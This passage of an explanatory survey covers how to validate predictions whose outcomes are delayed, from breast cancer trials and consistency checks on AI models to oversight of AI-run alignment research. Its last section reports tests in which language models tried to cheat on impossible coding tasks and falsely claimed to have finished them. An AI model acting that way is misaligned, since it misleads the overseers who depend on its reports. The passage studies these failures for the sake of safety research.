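Language models present a further problem because their training data may include the outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) warns that testing a forecasting model on past questions is difficult if we do not know what its training data contained. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by using only questions published after the models' training data ended, and by limiting searches to news from before each question appeared. This limits the test to recent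 events, so it cannot show how well a model predicts outcomes that take ten years to arrive.

### COMET: randomizing treatment after diagnosis

Investigators can randomize treatment to learn whether a detected disease needs it. The American trial COMET did this for ductal carcinoma in situ, a breast cancer confined to the milk ducts. According to *De-escalation of breast surgery for early stage breast cancer*, women could join if a biopsy showed a low or intermediate grade and no invasive cancer.

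The investigators assigned 957 women either to surgery, with or without radiotherapy, or to active monitoring. Monitored women had a mammogram every six months and could take hormone-blocking drugs. The main outcome was invasive cancer in the same breast within two years. *The Canadian Breast Cancer Symposium 2025* reports this outcome in 4.2% of the monitoring group and 5.9% of the surgery group, so monitoring passed the test of not being unacceptably worse than surgery.

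Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, explains that the surgery group had more invasive cancer because surgeons discovered cancers that were already there when the women joined. A biopsy samples only part of the lesion, and *Ductal carcinoma in situ* cites reports that it misses invasive disease in up to 26% of cases. If a woman has surgery, the pathologist finds the hidden cancer at once and it counts as an event, but if she is monitored, it counts only when a scan reveals it. Treatment therefore alters the outcome measure even in a randomized trial, because the outcome is a diagnosis.

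Hidden cancers cause the opposite mistake in the monitoring group. An invasive cancer that the first biopsy missed can look like progression when doctors find it later (*Leveraging endocrine sensitivity in ER-positive DCIS*).

Many women also did not follow their assignment. Only 52% of those assigned to surgery complied, which made the two groups' care more alike and made it easier for monitoring to pass. Among women who did follow their assignment, the rate of invasive cancer was 8.7% with surgery and about 3.1% with monitoring. After allowing for the hormone-blocking drugs, Thorat estimates that about half of the hidden invasive cancers would regress or take more than two years to become detectable under monitoring. That would mean some invasive cancers are harmless too. But this comparison is no longer randomized, and women who accepted surgery may have had more worrying lesions than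 those who declined it.

Two years is also too short to judge progression. In an earlier trial that Thorat cites, the women who progressed to invasive cancer after surgery alone did so after a median of 4.9 years. The COMET result is reassuring about the first two years of monitoring, but it provides little evidence about the next ten.

Similar trials show how hard it is to randomize treatment:

- The British trial LORIS stopped recruiting after randomizing 187 women, as *Low-risk DCIS. What is it?* reports. One reason was that pathologists were classifying fewer cases as low-grade.
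- The Dutch trial LORD, which planned to measure invasive cancer at ten years, gave up randomization and became a study of monitored women. Thorat takes this and the low compliance in COMET as signs that many women prefer monitoring.
- The Japanese study LORETTA gave every woman the drug tamoxifen instead of surgery. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* gives an estimated five-year rate of invasive cancer of 9.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 16.1%), above the 7% that the investigators had set as the limit. With no surgery group, the study can't show how many of those cancers were present at the start.

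Before these trials, researchers had to rely on records of women who had not had surgery. *Paradigm Shift toward Reducing Overtreatment of Ductal Carcinoma In Situ of Breast* describes a study of 57,222 American women, of whom 1,169 had no surgery. Among women with low-grade disease, breast cancer survival was the same with and without surgery. The study measured deaths, which COMET cannot yet do. But nearly half of the 1,169 went without surgery because a doctor had not recommended it, and those doctors may have known something about the women that was not in the records.

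A trial like COMET could also test a classifier. Researchers could score the mammograms taken at the start and check whether surgery helps women with high scores more than women with low ones. If it does not, the score may detect disease without indicating how dangerous it is. COMET itself is too small for this, since the reported rates imply only about 50 invasive cancers in all.

### Consistency tests for superhuman classifiers

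Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, propose a test that, unlike all these designs, does not depend on an outcome. Even if nobody knows the right answer to either of two questions, we may know how the answers must be related. If a model's answers violate that relationship, at least one of them is wrong, although we do not know which.

The first test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of the equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. In another case, its estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to zero after it played its own recommended move. Giving the program eight times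 as much search reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A method designed to find inconsistencies found as many as nine times more than random sampling.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, whether defendants should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, the model denied bail to a defendant but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Researchers can see that something is wrong in these cases without knowing the correct bail decision.

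For forecasts, the rules come from probability. The chance that an event will happen and the chance that it won't must add up to 100%, and rewording a question should not change the answer. Fluri and colleagues tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by telling it to consider each question together with its opposite. The table shows how often GPT-4 broke a rule by a wide margin.

| Rule | Original instructions | Told to consider the opposite |
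|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording does not change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction improved the rule it targeted and did nothing for the others, which may have got slightly worse.

### Consistency without accuracy

Paleka and colleagues asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives each of two opposing candidates a 60% chance of winning, the trader can bet against both and make money whoever wins. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 otherwise).

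Among the models Paleka and colleagues tested, less consistent forecasters generally had worse Brier scores. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions drawn from news articles. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is partly due to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate.

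They then built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the rules they targeted, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of their ten checks, including the ones on opposites and rewording.

Training can improve both accuracy and consistency to some extent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast reduced the trader's guaranteed profit by 15% overall, although consistency on opposites got worse. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced violations by 82 to 90%. A language model asked to reconcile the forecasts without that training removed every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. Yuan and colleagues' training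 used the outcomes of past questions, so consistency alone did not produce the gain in accuracy.

Comparing classifiers has a similar limit. If two programs give opposite verdicts on 10 of 100 scans, exactly one of them is wrong on each of those scans, so at least one program has made five or more errors. But if they agree on all 100, both could be right every time or wrong every time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalizes this point and uses disagreements to build alarms for unreliable AI judges. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) also accepts that logical consistency cannot show that judges who agree are correct.

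A classifier can pass all these tests and still contribute to overdiagnosis. Suppose a cancer classifier's score always equals P(Y|x), the true chance that the person has the disease. Its scores are always consistent, because true probabilities obey the laws of probability, and two such classifiers would agree on every scan. But either one could rank a patient with a probably harmless tumour above one with a probably dangerous tumour.

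Asking the classifier for the chance of dangerous disease as well adds only a weak constraint. This chance cannot exceed the chance of disease, so a model that gives 60% for dangerous disease and 50% for disease has made an error. But if it gives 50% for disease, any answer from 0 to 50% for dangerous disease passes the check.

Fluri and colleagues also note that a model can pass the tests and still have faults, and that the tests are not designed for predictions that change the outcome. A doctor who hears that a patient will probably die may change the treatment, so two predictions can differ without either being wrong.

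### Experts who can only rule answers out

Some tasks are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but can often say that it is not a heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI's accuracy from such statements, known as complementary labels:

1. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist.
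2. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is correct.
3. If the specialist says no, they record that answer as ruled out.
4. They count q, the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer.

A wrong AI answer has one chance in K − 1 of being the one the specialist ruled out. If A is the AI's accuracy, then 1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so

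A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 70%.

Each such label carries less information than a correct answer would. To get an equally precise estimate, researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. They need about four times as many with four options and an accuracy of 70%, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

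In a test on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, ordinary labels gave an estimated accuracy of 70.4% and complementary labels gave 68.8%. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimates were 19% and 11%, and the 11% estimate was very imprecise. Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' replies from known answers, so the tests confirm the mathematics but do not show how reliably real specialists would rule out categories.

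The method could help evaluate a program that chooses among many diagnoses, but it cannot detect overdiagnosis. Suppose the possible answers are "no cancer", "harmless cancer" and "dangerous cancer". A pathologist who sees cancer cells can rule out the first. No specialist can reliably tell the other two apart, so nobody can supply the labels the formula needs.

### Fixing a forecast before the outcome arrives

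When nobody can grade a prediction yet, researchers can at least make sure that nobody changes it later. *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) describes RouteCast, a system that scores business plans years before anyone knows whether they will succeed. A language model extracts facts and proposes the steps of a plan. Fixed code then calculates a provisional score, using only evidence available at the time of scoring. Later outcomes can improve future versions of the code but cannot change the stored score.

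Manchuliantsau tried the system on 21 young companies from 2012 to 2014, six of which had succeeded. It had an AUC of 0.756, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.471 to 0.980, so it may have been no better than chance. A simple formula had an AUC of 0.700.

The pilot is more useful as a warning about testing on archived cases. A language model's AUC was 0.678 without the companies' names and 0.761 with them. The model may have recognised companies that later became famous, though with 21 cases the difference could be chance. Manchuliantsau also found that leaving a risky step out of a plan can raise the plan's score, because a missing step adds no cost and no chance of failure.

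A hospital could use the same idea by storing the model's version, each patient's score and a definition of success before follow-up begins. That would prevent arguments like the one over whether GRAIL should count stage IV cancers alone. It would not shorten the wait for outcomes, and if the stored definition of success were "diagnosed with cancer", the hospital would still credit the model for overdiagnosed cancers.

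### Writing the costs of errors into training

Developers might try to solve the problem earlier, during training, by giving more weight to the errors that matter most. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it seems sensible to make the loss for a missed case 99 times as large.

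Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this on chest X-rays in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained one version of a program with the 99-to-1 weighting and another without it, then applied the weighting to the second version's predictions. They compared the two by their weighted loss, averaged over five training runs, where lower is better.

| Condition given extra weight | Weighted during training | Weighted afterwards |
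|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |

The version trained without the weighting did better in every case, even though the other version was trained on the measure used to judge them.

The explanation is that a program has to learn what the X-rays show as well as decide what to report. If q is the true chance of pneumonia, the best report under a weighting of 99 to 1 is

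99q / (99q + 1 − q).

A program trained with the weights reports 84% for a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia and 96% for a patient with a 20% chance. The second patient is four times as likely to have the disease, but the two reports are almost the same, so the program gains little from learning to tell such patients apart. Applying the weights after training avoids this problem, because the program learns the actual probabilities as well as it can and doctors then act on any probability above 1%.

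The advantage was smaller when Autor and colleagues looked at final yes-or-no decisions, which improved by about 6% for pneumonia but not for an enlarged heart or infiltration. The experiments also covered only the sorting of images, so they do not show that weighting during training is always a mistake.

Neither version helps if the label is wrong. When the label is "cancer", a penalty of 99 for a missed case also applies when the missed tumour is harmless. The heavier penalty makes the program more likely to raise an alarm, which can increase overdiagnosis.

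Weighting a classifier's output after training makes it easier to use outside evidence about harm. In the British prostate data, the estimated chance that a screen-detected cancer would have been found within 15 years without screening was 84% for a man of 50 and 42% for a man of 80. If a classifier gives both men a 10% chance of cancer, a doctor can multiply to get 8.4% and 4.2%. When better estimates arrive, the classifier doesn't need retraining. But the correction is only as good as those estimates, which come from long trials, and it treats all tumours in men of the same age alike.

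### When AI does the checking

AI developers may soon face the same difficulties in judging research done by AI. One plan for making very capable AI systems safe is to have AI agents do much of the research into making AI behave as people intend, known as alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that this could produce convincing but badly misleading evidence of safety, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

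Their argument starts from the lack of a usable outcome, since developers cannot safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster. Developers rely instead on stand-ins such as tests of honesty, but people have to judge what those tests imply, and their judgement on such questions is often poor. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment research a mistake might come to light only after the system was in use.

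Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, or use arguments that no human can follow.

Papers may also share errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%. Agents with the same training are more likely to share such an assumption than researchers with different backgrounds.

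The paper is an argument about what could happen, and its evidence is indirect. It cites one test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and another in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29% of the time. These results show that models produce misleading work, but the testers caught it, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

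They suggest testing agents on research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ended, so that the testers know the answers but the agents don't. This is the archive method again, and it has a similar gap because it covers only projects whose results people could judge, while the greatest concern is about results that people can't judge.

### Which check addresses which difficulty

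| Check | Wrong target | Delay | Confounding by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized screening, followed to death | Avoided, if investigators also estimate overdiagnosis | Remains, often for decades | Avoided |
| Acting on a random half of the alarms | Avoided if the outcome is death | Remains, but with fewer people to follow | Avoided, within ethical limits |
| Silent running | Depends on the outcome recorded | Remains | Avoids the classifier's influence, but not that of ordinary care |
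| Archived inputs | Depends on the outcome recorded | Avoided | Remains, with the treatments of the time |
| Randomized treatment after diagnosis | Partly avoided; COMET counts invasive cancers, not deaths | Remains | Avoided for the treatments compared, unless treatment also affects detection |
| Consistency tests | Remains | Avoided | Remains |
| Experts who rule answers out | Remains | Avoided | Remains |
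| Provisional scoring | Remains, but the target is fixed in advance | Remains | Remains |
| Weighting the costs of errors | Remains unless the label records harm | Remains | Remains |
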